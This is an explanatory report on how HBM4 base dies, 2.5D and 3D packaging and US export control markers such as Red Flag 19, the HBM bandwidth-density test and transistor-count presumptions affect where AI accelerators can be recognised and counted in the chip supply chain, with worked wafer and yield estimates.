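# How HBM4 base dies, 3D stacking and co-packaged optics change where AI accelerators can be recognised in the supply chain

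## Where AI accelerators were recognisable up to 2023

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large-scale arithmetic of training and running AI models. As with any other chip, a factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies, each a single piece of silicon. A packaging plant then encloses one or more dies in a housing with electrical contacts. By the early 2020s, accelerators differed from other chips because their housing held one very large die for the arithmetic and, right beside it, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In HBM, memory dies sit on top of one another and connect to the processor through a very large number of parallel wires.

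Nobody can tell from inspecting a die how it will be used. Anyone who wants to count AI accelerators, including governments that restrict their export, therefore has to rely on markers, which are physical features or production records that help tell an accelerator from other chips. Firms in the supply chain differ in their visibility, meaning how well they can identify and count accelerators at their own stage of production.

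Since 2024, three changes in chip design have begun to shift where AI accelerators can be recognised in the supply chain. Factories that specialise in processors now often make the bottom die of each memory stack, which memory makers used to make themselves. Chipmakers are also bonding dies directly on top of one another and starting to put optical links inside the package. The H100, which the American chip designer NVIDIA introduced in the second half of 2022, is a good example of the earlier arrangement, which had settled by 2023.

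### The compute die

NVIDIA owns no chip factories. According to its annual report (NVIDIA, 2024), Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung make its wafers; Micron, SK hynix and Samsung sell it memory; and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products.

TSMC, a logic foundry that makes processor-type chips to other firms' designs, made the H100's compute die, which does the arithmetic. NVIDIA says the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has over 80 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 4N process node. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, usually named in nanometres.) *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the die at 814 square millimetres and traced it to TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, which also ran the company's ordinary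 5-nanometre production.

At this stage TSMC knows whose design it is making, how large the die is and how many wafers it has started, but not necessarily how many accelerators will exist a month later. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA had ordered large numbers of wafers well before it could use them, and TSMC was keeping them almost finished in a "die bank", on its own books as work in progress, until it had room to package them. The same early orders included NVSwitch, a chip that connects accelerators to one another. Wafer records could therefore cover many more accelerators than had been finished, and they also included other large chips for the same customer.

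### The memory stack and its base die

The memory came from another company and mostly from another country. In June 2022, the South Korean company SK hynix began producing HBM3, the generation of memory used in most H100s. A year later, Patel and colleagues put its share of the HBM3 market at over 95%.

An HBM stack starts as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how the maker turns them into a stack. It etches holes into each wafer and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that pass through a die. It then grinds the wafer thin enough to expose the TSVs, puts solder bumps on both faces, and stacks the dies on top of a base die, with eight in the usual H100 part. SK hynix melts the solder joints together in a batch and moulds the whole stack in one step. If each bond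 succeeds 99% of the time, only about 92% of eight-high stacks survive, so finished stacks are much better to count than memory wafers.

The base die links the memory above it to the processor. *The Era of High Bandwidth Memory* (Tran, 2016), a tutorial from SK hynix, shows its three regions: a physical interface circuit (PHY) that exchanges signals with the processor, a field of TSVs, and test logic with its own contacts. *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on computing inside memory, describes the same regions.

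The memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads and writes, sat on the compute die rather than the base die. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists ten 512-bit controllers for the five stacks of the main H100 version, or two for each stack's 1,024 data lines. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Samsung still told the Hot Chips conference that the standard base die was limited to basic data and test functions.

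Memory makers produced the base die in-house. SK hynix (2024) said it had used its own technology for base dies up to HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. TrendForce (2025), citing the Korean newspaper Digital Daily, reports that DRAM makers generally designed the logic and produced it on their DRAM lines. This does not fully fit Samsung, whose Hot Chips table lists its earlier base dies on an "older logic process". But Samsung runs both memory and logic factories, so it could also make the dies in-house.

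A packaging plant therefore received each stack as one finished component, which the industry calls a "known good stacked die". ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that stacks are tested first because a faulty one would waste an expensive package. The component was also standard, with nothing on its base die specific to the H100. Tran gives fixed outer dimensions (7.75 by 11.87 millimetres for the second generation) and a standard pattern of contacts, and presents HBM as a product with several suppliers.

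SK hynix knew how many stacks of each kind it had sold and to whom, but it never handled the compute die. A stack's capacity was hard to tell from the outside. When SK hynix raised HBM3 from 8 layers to 12, and from 16 to 24 gigabytes, it kept the package the same size.

### 2.5D packaging, where the parts met

2.5D packaging joined the compute die and the memory stacks by placing them side by side on a finely wired layer called an interposer. The interposer was necessary because each stack needs more than a thousand separate connections to the processor, and Patel and colleagues point out that neither a circuit board nor the base of an ordinary package can carry wires that densely.

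TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the main variant. TSMC first makes the interposer, which has no transistors, by etching holes partway into a blank wafer, filling them with copper and building layers of wiring on top. It then places tested compute dies and memory stacks on the interposer wafer, melts the solder under them in an oven and fills the gaps with resin. Next, it grinds the underside of the wafer until the wafer is about 100 micrometres thick and the copper is exposed, and adds larger solder bumps. Finally, it cuts the wafer into units, each corresponding to one accelerator, and mounts each unit on a substrate, the base that connects to the circuit board.

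Before packaging, no single site had all the parts. Fab 18 had the large processor dies, SK hynix had the memory stacks, and an interposer with no chips mounted on it is just a wafer of wiring. The packaging line had all three in a fixed ratio, so the firm running it could check the number of large dies going in against the number of stacks and the number of packages coming out. For the H100, that firm was TSMC, which also held the wafer records.

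Companies other than TSMC could also package chips with HBM. Amkor, an OSAT (a firm that packages and tests chips made by others), did the 2.5D packaging for the first graphics chips with HBM in 2015. But OSATs had to buy their interposers or silicon bridges from a foundry such as UMC, while a leading foundry could make its own alongside the compute dies. Patel and colleagues give this as the reason foundries typically did the work in-house. By mid-2023 almost every system with HBM used TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Some Baidu accelerators, which Samsung packaged, were an exception.

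Packaging also limited production. On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive C. C. Wei said the company could supply enough wafers for AI chips but could not fill every order for CoWoS packaging, and that it planned to double CoWoS capacity in 2024. While the shortage lasted, packaging output was a far better indicator than wafer output of how many accelerators were reaching customers.

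After packaging, the parts went to contract manufacturers, who mounted them on boards and in servers. The manufacturers could recognise accelerators by their product numbers, so they hardly needed physical markers. They did have to be careful about whether they were counting products or packages, because the H100 NVL is sold as one product but contains two packages.

### Three tests for a marker

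A marker can be useful in three ways. It can be specific to AI accelerators rather than shared with many other chips. It can be countable, with a count that converts into a number of accelerators. And it can be verifiable by an outsider without relying on the manufacturer's word.

Die size and process node both do moderately well on the first test, size better than node. A lithography machine can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at once, and the H100's compute die took up about 95% of that area. Wei told analysts that AI chips of every type shared a "very large die size", though his list included general-purpose processors (CPUs). Node is a much weaker indicator. In the second quarter of 2023, 5-nanometre technology accounted for 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue, while AI server processors, again including CPUs, accounted for about 6% of total revenue. Most 5-nanometre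 wafers must have been for other products, such as phones and PCs. The foundry can count dies exactly, subject to the die bank. An outsider has to open the package to measure the die, and needs an electron microscope to learn anything about the node.

HBM was the more specific marker by 2023, but it had not always been. The first product to use it was a gaming chip, AMD's Fiji (Grunewald and Akula, *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026). AMD went back to cheaper memory for its gaming cards after 2017, and every leading AI accelerator now uses HBM. Some other chips also use it, including FPGAs, which users can rewire after manufacture. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) used 36 stacks from FPGA boards. Stacks are easy to count, and three companies make 97% of HBM wafers, so there are few places to count them. Converting that count into a number of accelerators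 is less reliable, because designs use different numbers of stacks. The main H100 version uses five and Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight, so a million stacks could mean 200,000 H100s or 125,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Interposers are mostly found in the same packages as HBM, because HBM needs one. According to Patel and colleagues, AI already accounted for the vast majority of CoWoS demand in mid-2023, with networking chips, supercomputing and FPGAs making up the rest. Each package has one interposer, so counting interposers after the wafer is cut gives the number of packages. Before then, the number per wafer depends on the design, because interposers vary in size. The largest at the time, for AMD's MI300, covered up to 3.5 times the area a lithography machine prints at once. The interposer is the hardest of the four for an outsider to observe, because it is hidden between the dies and the substrate.

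The finished package does best on all three tests, mainly because it combines the others. Networking chips may have an interposer and CPUs may have a large die, but few products have a near-maximum die surrounded by HBM on an interposer, and most of those are accelerators. A scientific supercomputer may use the same part, so the package identifies the chip but not its use. Each package is one accelerator, and an inspector can hold and measure it. *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, from the commercial teardown laboratory TechInsights, describes an H100-generation package from a server. The package measures 58.40 by 55.20 millimetres, is 5.48 millimetres thick, and has six 16-gigabyte stacks from SK hynix.

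### What a teardown shows

The main H100 version has five memory stacks but appears from above to have six, because the package also contains a dummy die, a piece of silicon that provides mechanical support. Yole Group's *Nvidia H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a study based on 3D X-ray images and cross-sections, analyses this dummy die separately from the processor, the memory and the interposer.

TechInsights' later report *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes the stack itself in more detail. Analysts removed a Micron HBM3E stack from an NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra accelerator, which came two product generations after the H100 but still used the older type of base die. They X-rayed the stack, cut through it, imaged the cut faces with an electron microscope and stripped the dies layer by layer. They found 12 memory dies of 24 gigabits each, 36 gigabytes in all, on one logic base die, and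 identified the Micron process used to make the memory. The report also covers the spacing of the connections, the density of the TSVs, the bonding materials, the resin between the dies and the method of cutting the dies from the wafer. These details differ between suppliers. A similar study, TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), also found 12 memory dies and one base die in a Samsung stack from a competing accelerator.

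An outsider with a laboratory can establish who made a stack, which generation it is and what it was attached to, without the manufacturer's help. Doing so destroys the stack, and the result covers only one unit out of hundreds of thousands. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) reports an experiment in which engineers built HBM-like stacks from dies 50 micrometres thick and used 3D X-ray microscopy to look for voids and misaligned joints without damaging the stacks. Counting the dies in a stack requires much less detail than finding flaws in solder bumps 20 micrometres wide, so an inspector who only wanted to confirm that a package held real memory could probably do so with X-rays alone, without destroying anything.

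## Export rules that relied on these features, 2023 to 2025

The United States restricts exports of AI accelerators according to how much arithmetic they can do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes US export controls, set the first limits in October 2022. The limits affect factories in Taiwan and South Korea because US law covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

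The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). An exporter calculates it by doubling the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and multiplying the result by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. That is enough to put it in entry 3A090.a of the US control list, which covers the most powerful chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under this entry if its TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic silicon is at least 5.92.

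A foundry cannot determine a chip's TPP by examining the wafer, and a customer who wants to evade the controls will give a false figure if asked. Between 2023 and 2025, BIS therefore added tests based on physical features that manufacturers could check for themselves.

### Red Flag 19

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) introduced the first such test, Red Flag 19. In US export law, a red flag is a warning sign that a seller must investigate before shipping. Red Flag 19 applies when a customer orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, or a computer or component containing such a chip. The manufacturer must assume that the product very likely needs a licence, whatever performance the customer states. It has to ask who will use the product, where and for what. If doubt remains, it should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

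The H100, with over 80 billion transistors, easily met both conditions. Neither a large networking chip without HBM nor a smaller FPGA with HBM raised the flag.

BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits, and that the flag did not help foundries judge them. A foundry that ships its dies to a separate packaging company also does not see what else goes into the package, so it may not know the final transistor count or whether the package contains HBM.

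In late 2024, press reports revealed that Huawei, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, had used dies made by TSMC in its AI accelerators. In January 2025, BIS added 16 organisations to its Entity List of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. Fourteen were listed under China and two under Singapore.

### HBM as a controlled item

In Red Flag 19, HBM was only a clue about the processor next to it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controlled the memory itself, on the grounds that advanced AI models need its capacity and bandwidth. Since 31 December 2024, exporters have needed a licence to send HBM to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

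Entry 3A090.c defines HBM as memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The exporter calculates this by dividing the memory's bandwidth by the area of the stack. If the stack is inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth and area of the package instead.

The second-generation stack in Tran's tutorial, for example, covers about 92 square millimetres. If each of its 1,024 data lines carries 2 gigabits per second, the stack delivers 256 gigabytes per second, or about 2.8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The limit therefore covers even memory that was well out of date by 2024. It also applies to memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard. An inspector can measure the area but needs a datasheet or an electrical test to find the bandwidth.

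Attaching the memory to logic can change its legal status. Under the notes to the entry, a package that contains both HBM and logic does not count as HBM if its "dominant function" is processing, and the performance limits for processors apply instead. For example, when TSMC mounted SK hynix's stacks beside an H100 compute die, the memory stopped being a controlled item in its own right and became part of a controlled processor. The entry gives no numerical test for which function is dominant.

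HBM permanently attached to a logic chip still counts as HBM if that chip is a control interface with a PHY. This description fits a traditional base die well, but fits less well if the base die also does some processing. Without this provision, a memory maker could have argued that every finished stack was a combination of memory and logic, since every stack has a base die.

Reports published after the control took effect described controlled HBM reaching China inside other packages.

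BIS also added the number of TSVs, a physical feature of HBM, to its rules for memory factories. Stricter controls apply to equipment and services for factories that make "advanced-node" DRAM, and BIS changed the definition of that term in January 2025. DRAM now qualifies if it has any one of the following: a memory cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, a memory density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 TSVs per die. BIS had taken the earlier limits from an industry roadmap and found that they did not match the DRAM that factories were producing.

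For a stack, the density calculation divides total capacity by footprint, so every added layer raises the result. A 16-gigabyte stack holds 128 gigabits and would exceed the limit on any footprint smaller than 640 square millimetres, about seven times the footprint of the stack in Tran's tutorial. The TSV condition applies to a single die and can identify memory meant for stacking before it is stacked, but only the memory maker or a teardown laboratory can count the TSVs.

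### The presumption for advanced logic chips

In January 2025, BIS reversed the burden of proof for foundries and OSATs. If they want to export a logic chip that was made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced node, or that has non-planar transistors (which rise above the surface of the silicon), they must now presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. From 31 January 2025, the original rule required a licence for any destination if the company could not rebut this presumption.

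The presumption does not apply to anyone else who sells the chip later, or to complete computers. BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to their designer or to a packaging company.

The presumption is so broad that it also covers phone and PC chips. It can even apply to an HBM base die, if a foundry makes the die on a sufficiently advanced node. BIS therefore provided three ways to exclude ordinary chips.

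The foundry can rely on a datasheet or other statement from an "approved" or "authorised" designer showing that the chip's performance is below the limits. BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but considers low-risk because of where they are based. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, and cannot have a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

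An authorised designer must also agree to let the foundry report on it to BIS every quarter. The report lists the name and model of each chip that falls, or is presumed to fall, under 3A090.a, and the quantity sold. It comes with a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the designer lacks a website, orders more chips than a company of its size would need, or pays above the market price.

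**The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package contains fewer transistors than a set limit.

An approved OSAT packages the chip and then gives the same attestation. BIS approved 24 companies for this purpose, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

The transistor limit depends on the year of export and on whether the package contains HBM:

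| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate figure in the text |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

HBM thus makes no difference to the limit until 2027, when the limit rises for chips without HBM but stays at 30 billion for packages with it. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue through 2028, but the regulation does not mention that year. The note's last paragraph contains a worse error. It has foundries presume that a package belongs in 3A090.a if its count is "below" 30 billion, where the preamble uses "exceeding". BIS reprinted both passages unchanged when it issued a correction under the same title in February 2025.

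None of these ways out of 3A090.a is meant for a real accelerator such as the H100, which belongs in that category. The H100 can still move between factories without an individual licence, under an exception for advanced-computing manufacturing. For the most powerful chips, the January 2025 rule limited that exception to those from approved or authorised designers.

The quarterly reports are the closest thing in these rules to an official count of accelerators at the foundry. But they cover only authorised designers, not approved ones such as NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Alphabet, so they leave out many of the best-known accelerators. They are much more useful for spotting a suspicious new customer than for estimating total production.

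### Estimating the number of transistors

Foundries and OSATs do not have to count transistors one by one. The rule gives them a formula for estimating the number on each die:

*approximated transistor count = transistor density of the node × area of the die*

The density is the number of transistors that can fit on a square millimetre at that node, not the number the designer put there. The package total is the sum of the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package, meaning those made at 16/14 nanometres or below or with non-planar transistors.

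BIS gives no densities for particular nodes. For a rough illustration, suppose that a 5-nanometre-class node can fit 140 million transistors on a square millimetre. A compute die of 814 square millimetres, the size of the H100's, would then have an approximated count of:

*140 million × 814 = about 114 billion*

NVIDIA's own figure for the H100 is just over 80 billion transistors, or about 98 million per square millimetre. The formula overstates the count by around 40% because real designs do not fill the whole die at maximum density. BIS accepted this error because a die with an estimate below the limit will also have a true count below it. The error makes no difference for a die as large as the H100's, since both figures are far above 30 billion.

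The overestimate matters more for mid-sized chips. At the same assumed density, a package reaches 30 billion transistors with 214 square millimetres of logic silicon, about a quarter of the H100's die. At the density NVIDIA achieved, it would need about 306 square millimetres. For chips between those sizes, the foundry or OSAT may use standard design software to estimate the transistor count from the layout file, which describes the shapes to be printed on the wafer.

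The sum has to cover the whole package because modern chips often consist of several dies. Two dies of 120 square millimetres each would count as 16.8 billion transistors apiece, well under the limit, but their total of 33.6 billion exceeds it. Dies count in full even when they are stacked on top of one another. Memory dies, the interposer and any base die made on an older process are not counted.

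BIS chose these two features because manufacturers could verify them. It wrote that the node is "immediately verifiable by the foundry", which runs the process. Verifying the transistor count requires the foundry and the packaging company to cooperate, because the foundry knows the size and node of its own dies and the packaging company knows which dies went into the package. Performance is much harder to check. Even a foundry with the design file may struggle to work out how fast the chip will run, and its contract with the customer may forbid it to examine the file.

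The rule is therefore considerably less specific so that it can be verified, and it relies on the exemptions to let phone and PC chips through. BIS expected them to work for nearly everyone, estimating that the rule would lead to only 375 additional licence applications a year. But the designer exemption, which BIS expected to cover most of the foundries' business, depends on the designer's statement about performance, which the foundry could not verify in the first place, rather than on a physical feature. The physical test applies mostly to companies that BIS has no particular reason to trust.

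### What is in force in December 2026

The January 2025 presumption has outlasted the better-known AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued a day earlier. That rule would have sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that the due diligence rule, which contains the presumption, was still in effect in mid-2026.

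BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the exemptions on 19 November 2026. If a chip designer or its ultimate parent company is based in a country for which the most powerful chips now need a licence, a transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT no longer rebuts the presumption, and only the designer exemption remains. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a Korean trade newspaper, lists these countries as China, Russia and other countries of concern, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. 이 reports that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count exemptions.

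BIS has in effect stopped accepting the physical test for these designers and now insists on knowing who they are. In other cases, foundries and OSATs can still use the transistor count. The limit for packages without HBM is due to rise to 35 billion transistors on 1 January 2027.

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the exception for advanced-computing manufacturing. The law firm also lists HBM as an existing entry, 3A090.c, which the new data-centre restrictions do not cover as a separate item. The December 2024 control on HBM exports therefore remains.

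The January 2025 rule also left Red Flag 19 unchanged, since it did not amend the part of the regulations that contains the red flags. The November 2026 rule does amend that part, although BIS mentions no change to this flag in its summary. The flag now matters less in practice because the presumption applies to far more chips and has a lower transistor limit.

Memory gained another role in licensing decisions for China in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The bandwidth limit applies to the memory attached to the processor, so the number and speed of the HBM stacks can decide whether a chip is eligible.

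The next scheduled change is the end of authorised designers' automatic status. The original rule set this for 13 April 2026, after which only companies that had applied for approval would have kept the status, for 180 days after applying. A few days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. The November rule's summary does not mention another extension. From January 2027, then, a foundry can no longer rely on the datasheet of a designer that has not applied, even one based in Taiwan or another partner country. If the chip has more than the permitted number of transistors, the foundry cannot use the packaging exemptions either.

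## HBM4 moves the base die to logic foundries, 2024 to 2026

Through HBM3E, memory makers generally produced their own base dies, so logic foundries had little reason to know how many HBM stacks the industry was building. For HBM4, which entered mass production in 2026, SK hynix now buys its base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre foundry line. Micron still makes its HBM4 base dies in-house but will use TSMC for HBM4E, the faster version due in 2027.

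### Why the base die changed

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published HBM4 in April 2025. According to the announcement on Business Wire, a stack now has 2,048 data lines to the processor instead of 1,024, and each line carries up to 8 gigabits per second. The bandwidth of a stack is therefore:

*2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2,048 gigabytes per second*

HBM3E delivers about 1.2 terabytes per second with half as many data lines as HBM4, each running at 9.4 gigabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*. JEDEC therefore lowered the official speed of each line in HBM4 but still raised the bandwidth of the stack by 70%. Memory makers have since gone well past the standard. Samsung (2026) says its HBM4 runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per line and can reach 13, or 3.3 terabytes per second per stack.

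Each extra line needs its own contact, driver circuit and wiring through the base die. The number of independent memory channels also doubled, from 16 to 32. Tom's Hardware writes that wiring all this on a memory process was "close to impossible". DRAM makers tune their processes for dense storage cells and offer fewer layers of metal wiring than logic foundries. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), a conference review for SemiAnalysis, cites the additional wiring layers and smaller transistors as the main reasons a logic process uses the area better. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025) adds that the flat transistors of DRAM processes lag behind modern foundries' fin-shaped transistors (FinFETs) in speed, signal quality and power.

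However, "close to impossible" was too strong. In its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron reported that HBM4 samples with an in-house base die ran at over 11 gigabits per second per line and more than 2.8 terabytes per second per stack. Those two figures are consistent only if all 2,048 lines work. A memory company can evidently wire an HBM4 base die without a foundry, and the argument is now over power and how much further the speed can rise.

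Base dies made on foundry processes use clearly less power. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung cut the voltage of the data interface from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4. TrendForce reports a drop from 1.1 to 0.8 volts for base dies on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, which are expected to be about 1.5 times as efficient. The energy needed to switch a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so TSMC's reduction alone would cut the energy of each switch by about 47%. The expected overall saving is smaller, about a third, presumably because other parts of the die do not benefit as much.

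The new process also leaves room for better test circuits. In Samsung's HBM3E, the base die could run only a few fixed test patterns. The HBM4 base die can issue the full set of standard memory commands at full speed, in any pattern the engineers program. This helps Samsung find weak stacks before a packaging plant joins them to an expensive processor.

### TSMC's 12-nanometre and 5-nanometre options

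TSMC offered memory makers two processes for HBM4 base dies. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*, gives the company's own comparison, with the cheaper process set to 1:

| | N12FFC+ | N5 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 | 0.39 |
| Logic speed at the same power | 1 | 1.55 |
| Power at the same speed | 1 | 0.35 |

N12FFC+ is a 12-nanometre-class process that TSMC developed from its 16-nanometre FinFET technology. TSMC intended it for stacks that sit beside the processor on an interposer, as in the H100. N5 is a 5-nanometre process, and its main attraction was contacts only 6 to 9 micrometres apart, which would let a packaging plant bond the stack directly on top of a processor. Tom's Hardware noted that neither TSMC nor its partners mentioned this use of N5 at a TSMC forum in November 2025, and inferred that it was not a priority.

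In practice, an N5 base die would be nearly the same size, despite the 61% reduction in the first row of the table. According to ServeTheHome's report on Samsung's Hot Chips talk, the memory dies mostly determine a stack's footprint, and most of a standard base die is passive wiring. A finer process shrinks the circuits without changing the die's outline, and the freed space can hold other functions, which made custom HBM practical.

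The number of base dies that fit on a wafer depends on the size of the memory dies stacked above them and hardly at all on the process node. A million base dies therefore take roughly as many wafers at 4 nanometres as at 12, which makes them easier to count.

### SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK hynix signed a memorandum with TSMC in April 2024 and planned to mass-produce HBM4 from 2026. It chose the cheaper process for the base die. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* (2026) reports that SK hynix's HBM4 combines 10-nanometre-class DRAM with a 12-nanometre base die from TSMC. Financial News (2026) reports that in August 2026 SK hynix announced mass production of the 12-layer version for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's new accelerator platform, and said that customers were qualifying a 16-layer version.

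TSMC can now see these base dies, and SK hynix still can, because it orders them and builds the stacks. When a stack goes into a CoWoS package, TSMC handles the base die twice, first as part of a wafer and later as the bottom layer of the finished stack. Only SK hynix knows how many stacks failed between those two steps.

Buying base dies from TSMC is expensive. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's estimate that a TSMC base die costs three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's memory dies. In a 12-layer stack, that would make the base die 20% to 25% of the cost of the silicon. This roughly agrees with an earlier report, which put it at up to 20% of the total production cost. The cost is one reason SK hynix is reportedly considering Intel as an additional supplier for HBM4E. SK hynix declined to confirm its plans and said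 "some of the reports are not true". If it does add Intel, TSMC will see only part of SK hynix's HBM4E output.

Samsung took the more aggressive route, starting mass production in February 2026 with a base die on its own 4-nanometre process, SF4, and a new generation of DRAM above it. Ahmad and colleagues judge Samsung's HBM4 to be faster than its competitors' but more expensive, even with any discount Samsung's foundry gives its memory business. They also estimate that the yield of the new DRAM wafers was only about 50% in 2025, though it has been improving.

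With HBM4, Samsung's production records for base dies have moved from one part of the company to another. No other company gains access to them, and outsiders learn only slightly more than before. In its July 2026 results, Samsung said that HBM4 shipments and demand for base dies from customers in the Americas had helped its foundry revenue. This confirms that base dies are now a noticeable part of the foundry's business, but they can't be counted from a revenue figure that also includes other chips. Samsung may yet use TSMC for custom products. Kwon (2026), in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*, found no settled contract in September, while Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*, reported an agreement a month later.

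Micron is the last supplier to move its base die to a logic foundry. Its HBM4 still uses an in-house base die, which Ahmad and colleagues class, like SK hynix's 12-nanometre choice, as a cheaper option than SF4. The delay did not keep Micron out of the leading products. S&P Global (2026) reports that its HBM4 shipments for Vera Rubin began in March 2026 and were growing about twice as fast as its 12-layer HBM3E shipments had. For now, only Micron can count its HBM4 base dies. TSMC will also be able to count Micron's base dies with HBM4E in 2027, because Micron has chosen it to make both the standard and the custom versions.

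TSMC can therefore see much more of the memory supply than it could in 2023, but in 2026 this includes SK hynix's HBM4 and not Samsung's or Micron's. Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, describes base-die supply as a contest on several fronts that started with a single vendor. If Intel wins some of the orders, the records will be spread across more foundries, even as foundries make more base dies overall.

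### From base-die wafers to accelerators

Suppose that someone knows how many base-die wafers a foundry has produced and wants to know how many accelerators they will supply. The usual estimate of the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

*dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

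HBM3 provides a starting point for the area. Patel and colleagues give SK hynix's HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which makes a 16-gigabit memory die about 100 square millimetres. The base die has to be about as large as the dies above it. On a 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives:

*707 − 67 = 640 base dies*

The true number for HBM4 is probably lower. I-Connect007's *JEDEC Approaches Finalization of HBM4 Standard, Eyes Future Innovations* reports that HBM4 has a larger footprint than HBM3. If the base die were 130 square millimetres, for example, only about 485 would fit on a wafer.

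Tom's Hardware gives the example of an accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks. A million such accelerators need 8 million working base dies, or 12,500 wafers if nothing fails. In practice they need more wafers, because some dies fail on the wafer, some stacks fail during assembly, and some packages fail at the end, which wastes all eight stacks.

Assume that 90% of the base dies on each wafer work. At a 99% success rate per bond, 88.6% of 12-layer stacks survive. For the final step, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, provides a figure from TSMC, rounded here to 98%. The number of base dies to start with is then:

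*8,000,000 ÷ (0.90 × 0.886 × 0.98) = about 10.2 million*

At 640 per wafer, that is about 16,000 wafers. Other assumptions give quite different totals for the same million accelerators:

| Assumptions | Base dies started | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 stacks, 100 mm² die, no losses | 8.0 million | 12,500 |
| 8 stacks, 100 mm² die, yields as above | 10.2 million | 16,000 |
| 8 stacks, 130 mm² die, yields as above | 10.2 million | 21,100 |
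| 8 stacks, 130 mm² die, 80% wafer yield, 98% per bond | 13.0 million | 26,800 |
| 12 stacks, 100 mm² die, yields as above | 15.3 million | 24,000 |

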